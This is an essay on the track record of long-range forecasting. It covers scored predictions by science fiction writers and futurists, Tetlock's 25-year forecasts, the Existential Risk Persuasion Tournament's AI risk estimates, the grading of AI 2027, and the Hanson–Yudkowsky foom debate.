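In *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* (2022), Holden Karnofsky drew a more hopeful conclusion. Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, had argued that advanced AI could make this the most important century in human history. The economist Tyler Cowen had responded to such claims by asking how well past thinkers had predicted the future. Karnofsky reported overall accuracy rates of 76% and 37% for two of the studies in Muehlhauser's review, one of which was Kott and Perconti's (2018) assessment of forecasts of military technology 20 to 30 years ahead. He had read only the abstracts, and he thought the rates hard to interpret without knowing how difficult the predictions were. A difference in difficulty could by itself account for the whole gap between the two rates.

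Karnofsky therefore commissioned a new study from Arb Research, a small firm, which scored the predictions of Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, the "Big Three" science fiction writers of the mid-twentieth century. Karnofsky picked them because they were famous for entertaining fiction, not for having been right. Arb used only their nonfiction and collected 475 documents, about a third of the total. It extracted the predictions about technology, marked each as right, wrong or ambiguous, and rated its difficulty from 1 (already generally known) to 5 (no trend to go on). The table covers predictions for 30 or more years ahead. The hit rates leave out ambiguous cases, and "difficult" means a rating of 4 or 5.

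| Author | Right | Wrong | Ambiguous | Hit rate | Hit rate on difficult predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 48% |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 58% |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 6% |

Karnofsky found Asimov's predictions impressive. In 1964 Asimov wrote that by 2014 only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars, and that people would use their phone screens to study documents and read books. He also expected ground vehicles to travel a foot or two off the ground. Karnofsky thought Clarke solid and Heinlein very poor, and he called the overall record "fine". He accepted that past futurists had been overconfident, but argued that people could be overconfident and still make interesting predictions that came true 40–50% of the time. He added that today's AI forecasters put in far more work than novelists guessing casually, and that their forecasts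 would be worth taking seriously even if they did only as well as Asimov.

The hit rates are uncertain. The three men got 171 predictions right and 218 wrong, and another 69 were ambiguous. Their combined hit rate is 44% without the ambiguous cases, 37% if those all count as wrong and 52% if they all count as right. Most of the predictions had no clear date, so Arb usually assigned them the average horizon of the same author's dated predictions. Only 18 predictions were difficult, purely about technology, clearly dated and clearly right or wrong, and 11 of those were right. Asimov's hit rate also can't be converted into a probability for AGI, because he chose what to predict.

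Readers on the forum LessWrong, where Karnofsky also published the piece, disputed individual scores. Heinlein wrote in 1949 that space travel would come in much less than fifty years. Arb marked this wrong because it took him to mean mass travel, and a reader objected that the first satellite flew eight years later. Heinlein also predicted that a giant radar net and an electronic "brain" would control all aircraft, which Arb marked right. After the same reader objected, the person who had collected the data changed that score to ambiguous and agreed that most of the entries were extremely far from modern forecasting questions.

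Another reader doubted that the choice of authors was neutral, because science fiction writers whose futures soon looked ridiculous may never have become classics. In that case, the Big Three were partly selected for being right. The AI researcher John Wentworth guessed that modern forecasters would do somewhat worse than the novelists, because people who write for institutions try to look respectable as well as to be accurate. He gave examples of the style he meant but no scores, and most of the modern forecasts have not yet come due.

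Also in 2022, the software engineer Dan Luu reached nearly the opposite conclusion from Karnofsky's. He scored predictions by the people on Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists, taking each prediction as written. Patrick Dixon was the most accurate at 10%, followed by Ray Kurzweil at 7% and Michio Kaku at 3%. Most of the others had made predictions that were too vague to score or were mainly about the far future. Kurzweil's admirers often credit him with 86% accuracy, but Luu got 7% by scoring a list of predictions that one of them had cited.

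Karnofsky relied on two earlier assessments of predictions that Kurzweil made in 1999. In the first, about as many predictions for 2009 were rated true or weakly true as false or weakly false. In the second, on predictions for 2019, the false and weakly false outnumbered the others by almost three to one. Volunteers in the second assessment rated 105 predictions on a five-point scale from true to false, and the number that count as true depends on how their ratings are combined. Three predictions (3%) count as true if the average rating has to be close to "true", six (6%) if the median rating has to be "true", and fourteen (13%) if "true" only has to be the most common rating.

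Luu thought many of the futurists did so badly because they applied one or two big ideas to every subject. Kurzweil's was that progress accelerates nearly everywhere. In 2001 Kurzweil wrote that the human lifespan was growing by almost half a year every year, and that within ten years it would be growing by more than a year every year. The actual gain at the time was about 0.2 years per year in the United States and 0.3 worldwide. Luu found better forecasts among people who knew one field in detail, such as the programmer Steve Yegge, who got about half of nine predictions right. But Luu picked these people from memory, which he admitted could bias the comparison, and Yegge was mostly predicting only five to ten years ahead.

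The economist Bryan Caplan has the best record in Luu's collection, and reports winning all 23 of his settled bets. He mostly bets against people who have made rash claims. Luu pointed out that someone who bets this way will never predict a big change until it is already very likely. Caplan's record is therefore good evidence that he can recognise a rash claim, but little evidence that he can tell when a real upheaval is coming.

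Researchers could compare many more records if scoring took less work. Arb's project took about eight weeks. In *Automating Arb’s Big Three Report*, Jonny Spicer asked OpenAI's o1 model to extract and score the predictions in a newspaper article by Asimov. The model found ten of the fourteen predictions that Arb had found and gave seven of those ten the same score as Arb. Some of this agreement came from Spicer adjusting his instructions to bring the scores closer to Arb's. A language model also cannot recover probabilities that an author never stated, and Spicer thought it inappropriate to calculate Brier scores for such texts.

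### A 25-year test with stated probabilities

Tetlock and colleagues had better material, because Tetlock had asked forecasters precise questions decades earlier and recorded their probabilities. Thirteen forecasters answered his questions about new nuclear powers in 1988, and 34 answered them in 1997. Each group considered 21 candidates, for a total of 42 questions at each horizon. The 1997 group also answered 40 questions about whether particular borders would change or regions would secede. The last of the 25-year forecasts came due in 2022.

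The researchers had no test of knowledge, so they classed forecasters as experts based on the forecasters' own accounts of their careers and publications. Four of the 1988 forecasters and eleven of the 1997 forecasters counted as experts on nuclear proliferation, and nine of the 1997 group as experts on borders. Within 25 years, the answer was yes for 5 of the 42 proliferation questions (12%) and 9 of the 40 border questions (23%).

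The table compares the forecasters' average Brier scores, where lower is better, with those of two simple rules. The first rule always gives a change zero probability. The second always gives the true base rate for that horizon, which is hard to beat because nobody could have known it in advance.

| Questions | Horizon | Always "no change" | True base rate | Non-experts | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
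| Proliferation | 5 years | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Proliferation | 10 years | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Proliferation | 25 years | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borders | 5 years | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders | 10 years | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Borders | 25 years | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

Over all three horizons, the proliferation experts scored an average of 0.034 and the non-experts 0.057. Both groups were well calibrated, so nearly all of the experts' advantage came from discrimination, the ability to separate events that would happen from those that would not. At 25 years, the experts had given an average probability of 72% to events that happened and 9% to those that did not, compared with 52% and 13% for the non-experts. The experts also raised fewer false alarms. Events they rated above 50% failed to happen 23% of the time, compared with 45% for non-experts.

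On borders, expertise made no detectable difference. The experts' error averaged 0.097 and the non-experts' 0.092, a gap well within what chance would produce. Error grew by roughly 0.005 for each further year, about 2.5 times as fast as the 0.002 for proliferation. The border forecasters' error was about a third lower than that of the base-rate rule at 5 and 10 years, but only about a tenth lower at 25 years.

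Tetlock and colleagues suggested that forecasters have more science to draw on for nuclear proliferation than for border changes. Physics and engineering determine what a country needs to build a bomb, but nobody has comparable principles for predicting when a border will move. The rationale for one set of forecasts from 1997 shows how such knowledge can help. The forecaster thought that India and Pakistan were about to declare themselves nuclear powers and that North Korea was five to ten years away. India and Pakistan tested weapons the following year, and North Korea tested one in 2006.

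These results show that people can sometimes forecast 25 years ahead with real skill, but not how often. The five positive answers on proliferation came from only three countries, because Pakistan and North Korea were on the list in both 1988 and 1997. A forecaster who happened to be right about India, Pakistan and North Korea would therefore look like an expert on the whole subject. The main significance test also counted each question once per time horizon, giving 126 observations. These are not independent, since a country that tests a bomb within 10 years has also tested one within 25, so the result is less certain than the test implies.

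The forecasters spent about a minute on each country and gave their answers in steps of 10 percentage points. The researchers told them to answer zero if they thought a probability was closer to zero than to 10%. As a result, 65% of the answers were zero. The rounding hardly affects the Brier scores, but we cannot tell from the data whether a forecaster who answered zero saw a 4% risk or none.

The researchers had also picked subjects in which change was uncommon but not unheard of, to give the forecasters what they called a sporting chance. They conceded that they had posed "easy questions in a placid period of history". Sceptics about long-range forecasting can therefore treat the better results on proliferation as an exception. Optimists can blame the border experts' poor results on the rushed conditions, though the proliferation experts worked under the same conditions.

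Tetlock and colleagues projected accuracy beyond 25 years. They assumed that the Brier score after *t* years follows the curve 1/(1 + (*t*/α)^(−β)), which rises from zero towards 1, and chose α and β to fit the data. On this projection, the proliferation experts would still do better after a century than someone who always says 50%, while the border forecasters would lose that advantage after a little over fifty years. But the curve has two adjustable parameters and was fitted to only three horizons. Always saying 50% is also a very weak benchmark when most of the events are rare. On proliferation at 25 years, always predicting no change scored 0.12, less than half the 0.25 scored by always saying 50%.

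Averaging the forecasts helped at every horizon, and most at 25 years. The researchers took this as a sign that much of the disagreement at that distance was noise, which cancels out when many answers are combined. The average also beat most individual forecasters. Someone who has to rely on a 25-year forecast may therefore do better using a group's average than trying to pick which member to trust.

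Tetlock's other large project, the Good Judgment Project, offers many more forecasts, but over much shorter periods, mostly one to six months. Muehlhauser reported results from an unpublished report by the project, using a measure that roughly captures how often a forecaster was on the right side of 50%. About 375 days before a question closed, ordinary forecasters did about as well as chance. Superforecasters did substantially better than chance, and about as well as they did at 125 days. Muehlhauser thought this was compatible with superforecasters' accuracy fading fairly slowly over longer periods, but he said that nobody could know. Ten years is almost ten times as long as 375 days, so their accuracy could still collapse within that time.

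Tetlock and colleagues later said that his 2005 book contained no data bearing directly on forecasts beyond five years. People sometimes cite his earlier work as proof that forecasting fails beyond that point, because he wrote that experts' accuracy "declined toward chance five years out". Muehlhauser checked the scores in the book and found a smaller drop than he had expected. Until the 25-year forecasts came due, there was little systematic evidence for or against the possibility of forecasting more than five years ahead.

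### Technologies that have never existed

The countries in the proliferation study were deciding whether to acquire a weapon that others had already built. Experts knew what a weapons programme looks like, and they could see which countries had one. Nobody has comparable knowledge of human-level AI or whole-brain emulation. One of Karnofsky's readers made a similar objection to his use of the science fiction writers. The reader thought AI taking over scientific research, or people uploading their minds, would be a far more fundamental change than anything in Asimov's list, and so doubted how much the list could show.

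Nuclear war is the closest thing to an unprecedented event in the 25-year study, since no country has used a nuclear weapon in combat since 1945. In 1997 Tetlock asked how likely it was that someone would use one. The proliferation experts gave an average of 5% for the next 10 years and 11% for the next 25, while the others gave 13% and 18%. No nuclear war occurred, so the experts scored better. The researchers calculated that if one had broken out between 1997 and 2007, the experts' Brier score would have been 0.85, worse than the non-experts' 0.73. The experts' good score on this question may therefore owe as much to luck as to judgment.

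The better scores would not have helped with longer-range forecasts either, because a reader in 2022 who believed only the experts would have had nearly the same long-range forecast as before. The experts put the risk of nuclear war in the next 50 years at 29%, and the others put it at 30%. For the next century, the figures were 40% and 42%.

In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala collected 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. More than a third of the predictors expected it 15 to 25 years after the time of writing. The experts contradicted one another, and their predictions resembled those of non-experts and older predictions that had already failed. This is good reason to distrust anyone's confidence about a date. But human-level AI had not arrived by 2012, so every prediction whose date had passed was necessarily too early, and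 the collection could not show whether any of the others would prove too late.

Forecasters may be better at predicting what will be possible than when. *The Year 2000* offers some support for this. Its best-rated predictions extended technologies that already existed in 1967, such as lasers, computers and satellites, while human hibernation did not exist then and still doesn't. But predictions about technologies known to be possible could also fail. American engineers blasted out a huge crater with a nuclear device in 1962, yet nuclear excavation was among the book's worst predictions because hardly anyone chose to use it.

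*Futurism's Track Record*, a post based on reading many old technology predictions, gives a similar impression of futurists in general. They tended to be far more accurate than educated opinion of their day about what would be feasible, but they were often too optimistic about dates and were poor at foreseeing a technology's long-term effects on society. Nobody has scored enough predictions to confirm this. If it is right, the record gives some support to the view Hanson and Yudkowsky shared, that machines could one day match human intelligence. It gives much less reason to trust either man about how quickly such machines would improve or who would control them.

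## Whether short-range skill shows whom to trust on long-range questions

Researchers can't yet score forecasts about 2100, but they can score forecasts about the next three years. If the people who forecast the near future best also agreed about 2100, their shared view would be more credible.

Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu, in *Forecasting forecaster accuracy*, used two seasons of a geopolitical tournament to study how to identify skilled forecasters. They cited growing evidence that skill is a stable trait, so people with accurate records tend to stay accurate. But this evidence compares people's accuracy on different sets of short-range questions. Using it to decide whom to trust about 2100 also requires assuming that skill carries over to questions decades away, and that skilled forecasters tend to agree on those questions. The first assumption will take decades to test, but researchers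 can already check the second, and the largest attempt used a tournament held in 2022.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 80 experts and 89 superforecasters (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025) to forecast threats to humanity from AI, pandemics, nuclear war and climate change. Analysts had classified applicants as experts based on their publications and work history.

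*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes the tournament's four stages. Participants first made forecasts alone. They then discussed their forecasts in separate groups of superforecasters and experts, and could revise them. Next, the organisers merged each superforecaster group with an expert group for a second round of debate and revision. Finally, each merged group saw the other groups' forecasts and arguments, and its members could revise once more. Participants typically spent dozens of hours on the tournament.

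The organisers offered prizes for accuracy on questions about 2024 and 2030. They could not do this for later dates, so they rewarded participants for predicting the other participants' answers. They also paid for written arguments that persuaded people.

A "catastrophe" meant the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and "extinction" meant fewer than 5,000 people left. Hadshar gives the median risks from AI in a summary written with the institute. The experts in the table are the 29 or 30 who specialised in AI.

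| Risk from AI | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Catastrophe | Experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction | Experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The experts' median probability of catastrophe by 2100 is nearly six times the superforecasters', and their median probability of extinction is about eight times as high. The blog Astral Codex Ten pointed out that survival to 2100 would still be very weak evidence about which group was right. The experts gave survival a 97% chance and the superforecasters 99.62%, so the Bayes factor would be less than 1.03.

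After four months of argument, participants disagreed nearly as much as at the start on the questions that had divided them most, such as extinction from AI, according to Morris, who also wrote with the institute. The organisers had expected the argument to bring the two sides together. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was more worried about AI than most, thought that 59 questions had spread the discussion too thinly. He noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning among the experts he dealt with, and he found that many superforecasters suspected recent AI progress was hype. When the institute went back to a few participants in May 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, most kept their forecasts.

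The experts were also an unusual sample. Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* noted that 51% of the experts had dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. About 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of effective altruists, a movement that pays a lot of attention to extinction risks, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The experts' median may therefore reflect who was willing to spend months on the subject more than what specialists in general believe.

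Estimates of very small probabilities also depend on the answer format. In a companion survey, members of the public gave estimates of extinction risk about a million times lower when they answered in odds, such as "1 in 1,000", than when they answered in percentages. A member of the institute's staff thought this would affect the tournament's participants less, but nobody had tested that.

### How the short-range forecasts turned out

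By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. (That total apparently counts each date and part of the 59 questions separately.) The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own field were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A sample of educated members of the public did far worse than the superforecasters and experts, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

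Individual participants did not beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, which may have been enough to beat the no-change rule but not the trend rule. The institute explains that many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. The dispute over 2100 is about whether AI will break the old trends, so accuracy on such questions may not show whom to trust about it.

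AI progress was an exception to the generally undramatic results. Both groups underestimated it, superforecasters by more. The table shows the probability each group gave to the actual outcomes. MATH is a set of competition problems, MMLU a multiple-choice exam across many subjects, and QuALITY a reading test on long texts.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts | Bayes factor for the experts |
|---|---|---|---|
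| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% | |

Spending on AI also exceeded the forecasts. The superforecasters' median forecast for the cost of the most expensive training run by 2024 was $35 million, but a 2023 leak put the cost of training GPT-4 at $63 million.

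Both groups expected too much progress in climate technology, and this time the experts did worse. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024. The superforecasters' median forecast had been $4.50 and the experts' $3.50. Machines that take carbon dioxide out of the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the median forecasts were 0.32 million for superforecasters and 0.60 million for experts. The experts had expected faster technical change than the superforecasters in both AI and climate technology, but were closer to the truth only on AI. Their better AI forecasts might therefore reflect either knowledge of AI or a general optimism about technology that happened to match AI's progress.

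The institute then compared each participant's short-range accuracy with their estimates of long-range risk. All the correlations were close to zero, and none was statistically significant. The most accurate forecasters did not tend to give higher or lower risk estimates, so on this evidence short-range accuracy does not show whose long-range estimates to trust.

The result rules out a strong link between skill and either view, but the test could have missed a modest one. With 169 people, a correlation has to reach about 0.15 to be statistically significant. If the true correlation between skill and low risk estimates is 0.2, and half the variation in scores on the 38 questions is luck, the expected observed correlation is 0.2 × √0.5, or about 0.14, which usually would not be significant.

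Other skilled forecasters disagree with the tournament's superforecasters. A reader of *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* pointed to Samotsvety, a small group with a very strong record in forecasting contests. Its members put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100 at 25%, assuming no earlier catastrophe. The superforecasters' 2.13% is for an AI catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity, which a takeover might not do, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. But that difference probably doesn't explain such a large gap.

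### What the Olympiad result is worth

In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Experts had given this a probability of 8.6% and superforecasters 2.3%, so the result favours the experts by a Bayes factor of 8.6/2.3, or about 3.7. Someone who had thought the two groups equally likely to be right about AI progress should now put the probability that the experts are right at about 79%. If no AI system had reached that level, the Bayes factor would have been 97.7/91.4, or less than 1.1, in favour of the superforecasters.

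This only compares the two groups with each other. Both had given the Olympiad result less than a 10% chance, so it would be odd to treat it as a triumph for either. Anyone who had given it 40% would gain a factor of nearly 5 over the experts and 17 over the superforecasters.

The four results together are stronger evidence than one alone, but probably much closer in strength to one than to four independent results. Multiplying all four factors in the table gives about 65, which would turn even odds into more than 98%, but this treats the outcomes as independent. On that assumption, superforecasters would have given all four together a chance of about 1 in 32,000, which few of them would have accepted if asked. Someone who saw the MATH result and concluded that language models were improving quickly would have raised their forecasts for the other three, so those results would then have surprised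 them much less.

The Olympiad result is even weaker evidence about extinction. A person's estimate of that risk depends on how likely they think powerful AI is and how dangerous they think it would be, and a mathematics contest bears mainly on the likelihood. A survey taken after the tournament helps to separate the two. Hadshar reports that the superforecasters who answered it had put extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.225%, and that they raised this to 1% when told to assume that AGI arrives by 2070. The experts raised their estimate from 2% to 6%. Assuming AGI narrowed the gap from about ninefold to sixfold, but the superforecasters' new estimate was still lower than the experts' original one. Only about two dozen experts answered, and the survey worded extinction slightly differently, so the exact ratios are not very reliable.

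Suppose, at the other extreme, that whichever group is right about how fast AI will progress is also right about how dangerous it is. Someone who began with even odds between the groups would have put the chance of extinction by 2100 at about 1.7%, halfway between 0.38% and 3%. After the Olympiad, they would put it at about 2.4%. If speed and danger are unrelated, the estimate stays at 1.7%. People who reject AI risk because they think AI progress is hype therefore have good reason to revise their estimates after such results, while those who expect fast progress and think people will keep control of AI have almost no reason to.

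Another weakness of the tournament's short-range questions was that people who were very worried about AI often gave the same answers as people who were not. Morris accepts that such questions therefore cannot show who is right about 2100.

In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that the people most concerned about AI made extreme forecasts at long range but not at short range. They suggest that participants looked more freely for evidence to confirm their views when the outcome was unlikely to embarrass them. This may be right, but someone who expects danger only after AI crosses some threshold would honestly give the same pattern of answers. Yudkowsky's theory, for example, allowed for years of unremarkable progress before a takeoff.

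### A second test, on 2025

Another survey lets us test the shortcut again. Around the start of 2025, 421 people forecast that year's AI progress for the AI Digest, which explains AI to the public. Most of them had heard of the survey through the AI Digest's newsletter and posts on X. The results are in *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends.

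The median forecasts for AI tests were good. Respondents expected a best score of 40% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and the result was 40.7%. They expected 88% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, and the result was 80.9%. On Cybench, which uses tasks from hacking competitions, they expected 62% and the result was 82%. Their forecasts of effects outside the laboratory were worse. The combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI reached $30.4 billion, nearly twice the median forecast of $16 billion. Respondents also expected 2% of Americans to call technology the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6% did.

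Respondents had also said when they expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people. Those who said later than 2030 were slightly more accurate on the short-range questions than those who said 2030 or earlier, but the difference was not significant. Again, short-range skill did not favour one view. However, 90% of the respondents expected such machines by 2040, so this test covered a narrow range of views and does not show how accurate people are if they think such machines are a century away.

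Epoch AI suggests that one reason for the tie is that two people can expect the same test scores but disagree about what they mean. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, has argued for timelines of several decades, while Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project expected AGI around 2031. Erdil's longer timeline is compatible with equally fast progress on tests if high scores are a poor guide to whether AI can do real jobs.

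### Why short-range results still count

Short-range results are still useful, even though they can't show whom to believe about 2100. They can show that AI is progressing faster or slower than a particular forecast predicted, and anyone whose view of 2100 rests on that forecast should then revise their view.

The expert panel that the Forecasting Research Institute started in 2025 is one example. It puts new questions to 339 experts roughly once a month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the great majority of the panel's forecasts fell far short of AI company leaders' warnings about imminent superintelligence. About half of the variation in the forecasts came from disagreement between experts, and half from each expert's own uncertainty. In 2026, the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*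 judged from recent test results that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress. The tournament's experts had made an error in the same direction three years earlier. Because the error was repeated, readers can correct for it, and they have reason to suspect that the panel's median date for AGI, 2050, is too late. The error does not support any particular earlier date, because underestimating test scores does not show how far those scores are from AGI.

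Some of the panel's questions will be harder to score. One asked panellists to predict the panel's own later opinion, which is different from asking how likely they think the outcome itself is. After a reader's criticism, the institute revised *Introducing LEAP* to correct how it had reported this question.

*AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's scenario, erred in the other direction. In the AXRP podcast episode *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland said the group had wanted the story to be as plausible as its level of detail allowed, and that its timeline was close to Daniel Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. The story gives no probabilities, so it has no Brier score. The group's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) instead compared rates of change, and found that the quantities the story had predicted were changing at about 65% of the predicted pace.

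The scenario was published in April 2025 and has AI take off during 2027, going from fully automated coding to superintelligence. That takeoff starts 21 months after publication and ends after 33. At 65% of the pace, it would run from about 32 to 51 months after publication, or from late 2027 to mid-2029. After allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff, the group got mid-2028 to mid-2030.

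The 65% depends on several choices. Seven of the fifteen predictions were about computing power, so the group averaged by category to keep these from dominating the result. A plain average of all fifteen gives 75%, and the median is 84%. At 84%, the takeoff would start around May 2027 instead of late that year. The group had also published a graph of AI's progress on long coding tasks that showed the wrong curve. Actual progress was at 66% of the pace on the published curve, but at 104% of the pace the group's model implied.

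Individual predictions varied just as much. The scenario predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion predicted. Most of the descriptive predictions were on pace, but the scenario had put the leading company three to nine months ahead of its rivals, and the group judged the real lead to be at most two months. One of the graders told a critic on the blog Second Thoughts that revenue had moved further ahead of the prediction since the grading.

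The authors assigned these grades themselves, but they published every prediction and score for others to check. The grades are good evidence that progress in 2025 was slower than the scenario predicted and, combined with the results from the institute's panel, that it was faster than most experts expected. They are weaker evidence about the takeoff. The AI Futures Project guessed that even at the end of 2026 it would be hard to be confident whether a takeoff would begin in 2027, and by November 2026 its forecasts had moved earlier again.

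Kokotajlo also has a longer record. In August 2021, before ChatGPT, he wrote *What 2026 Looks Like*, a year-by-year story that he reviewed with Collier (2026) in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*. He had foreseen training runs costing over $100 million, American restrictions on chip exports to China, a shift from larger models towards letting models work for longer, and AI assistants becoming useful in 2026. But he expected far more AI propaganda than appeared, wrongly predicted that the internet would split into separate political camps, and overestimated how quickly companies could build chip factories. Kokotajlo said that much of the story was not quantitative enough to judge and that he had been lucky with some of the exact years.

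The 2021 story looked five years ahead, much further than most AI forecasts that anyone has checked, and it was specific enough that it could have failed badly. Its record deserves some weight on how AI products develop, but less on takeoff or extinction, because nothing in the story up to 2026 tested either. People are also more likely to reread a 2021 story that proved accurate than the many that did not.

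### What resolves in 2030

The tournament's next large set of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Experts gave this a 9% chance and superforecasters 1%. If he does, the Bayes factor will be 9 in favour of the experts, larger than for any AI question resolved so far. If he doesn't, it will be 99/91, or about 1.1, in favour of the superforecasters, which is very weak evidence. The result will also depend partly on what Bostrom counts as AGI.

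Other questions cover the share of people in rich countries who are working or looking for work, American spending on computer research, and the share of the American economy that comes from software and information services. These bear more directly on Erdil's doubt about whether AI can do real jobs than test scores do. The remaining questions cover global temperature, hydrogen costs, carbon capture, nuclear weapons and international health emergencies. Both groups expected about two large health emergencies, so the outcome of that question will not favour either group.

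The 2030 results will also let the institute check whether people who did well on the first 38 questions do well on forecasts about eight years ahead, and whether the best forecasters at that range hold different views of long-range risk. That would be the tournament's first evidence on whether short-range skill carries over to longer ranges, though the range would still be under ten years. The participants also made forecasts for 2050, which could extend the test to 28 years.

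## What the evidence since 2008 has settled between Hanson and Yudkowsky

*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a 2023 post on the forum LessWrong, scored the debate and gave Hanson a slight lead, but commenters who knew the field disputed several of the verdicts. The scored items were also mostly side issues. Whether an AI that improves itself would leave everyone else behind is still an open question, though economists can now roughly estimate some of the quantities involved.

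### Scoring the debate in 2023

The author scored only predictions from the 700-page collection of the debate. Using one document made it harder to cherry-pick either man's best or worst predictions, and it provided a baseline, because both men had discussed the same questions at the same time. The author looked for predictions on which strong evidence had emerged over the next fifteen years, mostly kept those made more than once, and turned each into a statement that Yudkowsky would accept and Hanson would reject. The point went to the man whose followers would have been less surprised by what happened. Neither man had put probabilities on these statements, so the author had to judge the surprise by feel.

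| Statement, from Yudkowsky's side | Author's verdict | A commenter's reversal |
|---|---|---|
| Cyc, the hand-built database of facts, is not a promising route to AI | Yudkowsky | Hand-written AI is slow but still the only route, so Hanson |
| AI will come before whole-brain emulation | Yudkowsky, by a little | Language models are no step towards AGI, so neither |
| AIs will not easily exchange what they have learned | Hanson | Developers train new models from scratch, so Yudkowsky |
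| Improving one AI project will not help others much | Hanson | What one model learns does not improve another, so Yudkowsky |
| Algorithms matter much more than computing power | Hanson | Researchers' time was the real limit, so Yudkowsky |
| Human knowledge matters little beside the right architecture | Too unclear to call | The leading systems imitate people, so Hanson |
| Progress will come from a few insights, not many small improvements | Depends on the reading, but leaning to Hanson | GPT-2 and GPT-3 needed very few new insights, so Yudkowsky |

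The author concluded that Hanson had probably done a little better, and that other reasonable weightings gave results from a tie to a large win for Hanson. But two of Hanson's three clear wins come from the same development. AI developers converged on neural networks, and largely on one design, the transformer, which made it easier to reuse what a system had learned and to apply one project's improvements in another. Counting that convergence only once gives each side two clear wins.

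The reversals differ in quality. Those on Cyc and emulation came from a commenter who thought language models could never lead to AGI, and they fail if that view is wrong. The others came from people who took language models seriously. One of them would have postponed most of the verdicts, and thought it obvious only that short timelines and very general architectures favoured Yudkowsky, and that the importance of computing power, huge investment and large projects that sell their output to the world favoured Hanson.

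### Whether AI systems can share what they learn

The argument over sharing shows how the same point can be counted for either side. In Hanson's favour, the author pointed out that developers routinely build new applications on networks that others have trained. They can adapt a language model to handle pictures without great difficulty. They can even average the weights of two image generators (the numbers that store what each network has learned) and get a sensible mixture of both. Hanson had expected this kind of reuse once designs converged.

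One commenter was surprised that the author didn't give this item to Yudkowsky. Companies usually train each new large language model from scratch and throw away what the last one learned. Averaging weights works when two networks share a starting point and the early part of their training, but separately built models share neither. If one model has learned fact X and another has learned fact Y, there is no easy way to combine their weights so that both models know both facts. This is close to Yudkowsky's claim that two AIs would write their thoughts in different languages.

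Other commenters replied that developers had more ways to transfer knowledge than averaging. Hobbyists were already training small models on text that GPT-4 had written, which passed on some of its abilities. Researchers had joined an image network to a language model with one simple mathematical mapping, leaving both networks unchanged. One commenter proposed testing whether someone could join a model that knows only English and another that knows only Japanese into a translator, using less than 1% of the computing power that trained them. The sceptic answered that training a translator from scratch with the same amount of computing power would produce a better one.

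The two sides meant different things by sharing. Yudkowsky's prediction has held up fairly well for moving internal representations between models that companies train separately. Hanson's has done better for passing on abilities, because a rival can copy many of them from a model's outputs alone. Foom depends on whether others can catch up, so abilities matter more to it than internal representations do. The evidence on sharing therefore favors Hanson, at least while companies release their best models.

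### Computing power against algorithms

The author decided this item in Hanson's favor because modern deep learning took off when researchers ran known methods on much faster hardware. AlexNet, the image-recognition network that started the boom in 2012, used existing techniques but ran on graphics chips, which allowed it to be far larger. A commenter objected that researchers in 2008 would have gained more from the 2017 paper on transformers than from a shipment of modern chips, because nobody would have known what to do with the chips.

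Some of this disagreement is about what to count. According to figures in the comments, better algorithms reduced the computation needed to match AlexNet by a factor of 44 between 2012 and 2020, while the price of computation fell by less. Over the same years, the computation used in a single training run rose more than 10,000-fold, mainly because developers spent far more money. Algorithms therefore contributed more than cheaper hardware, but less than cheaper hardware and bigger budgets together. Another commenter doubted that the 44-fold figure reflected algorithmic progress in general.

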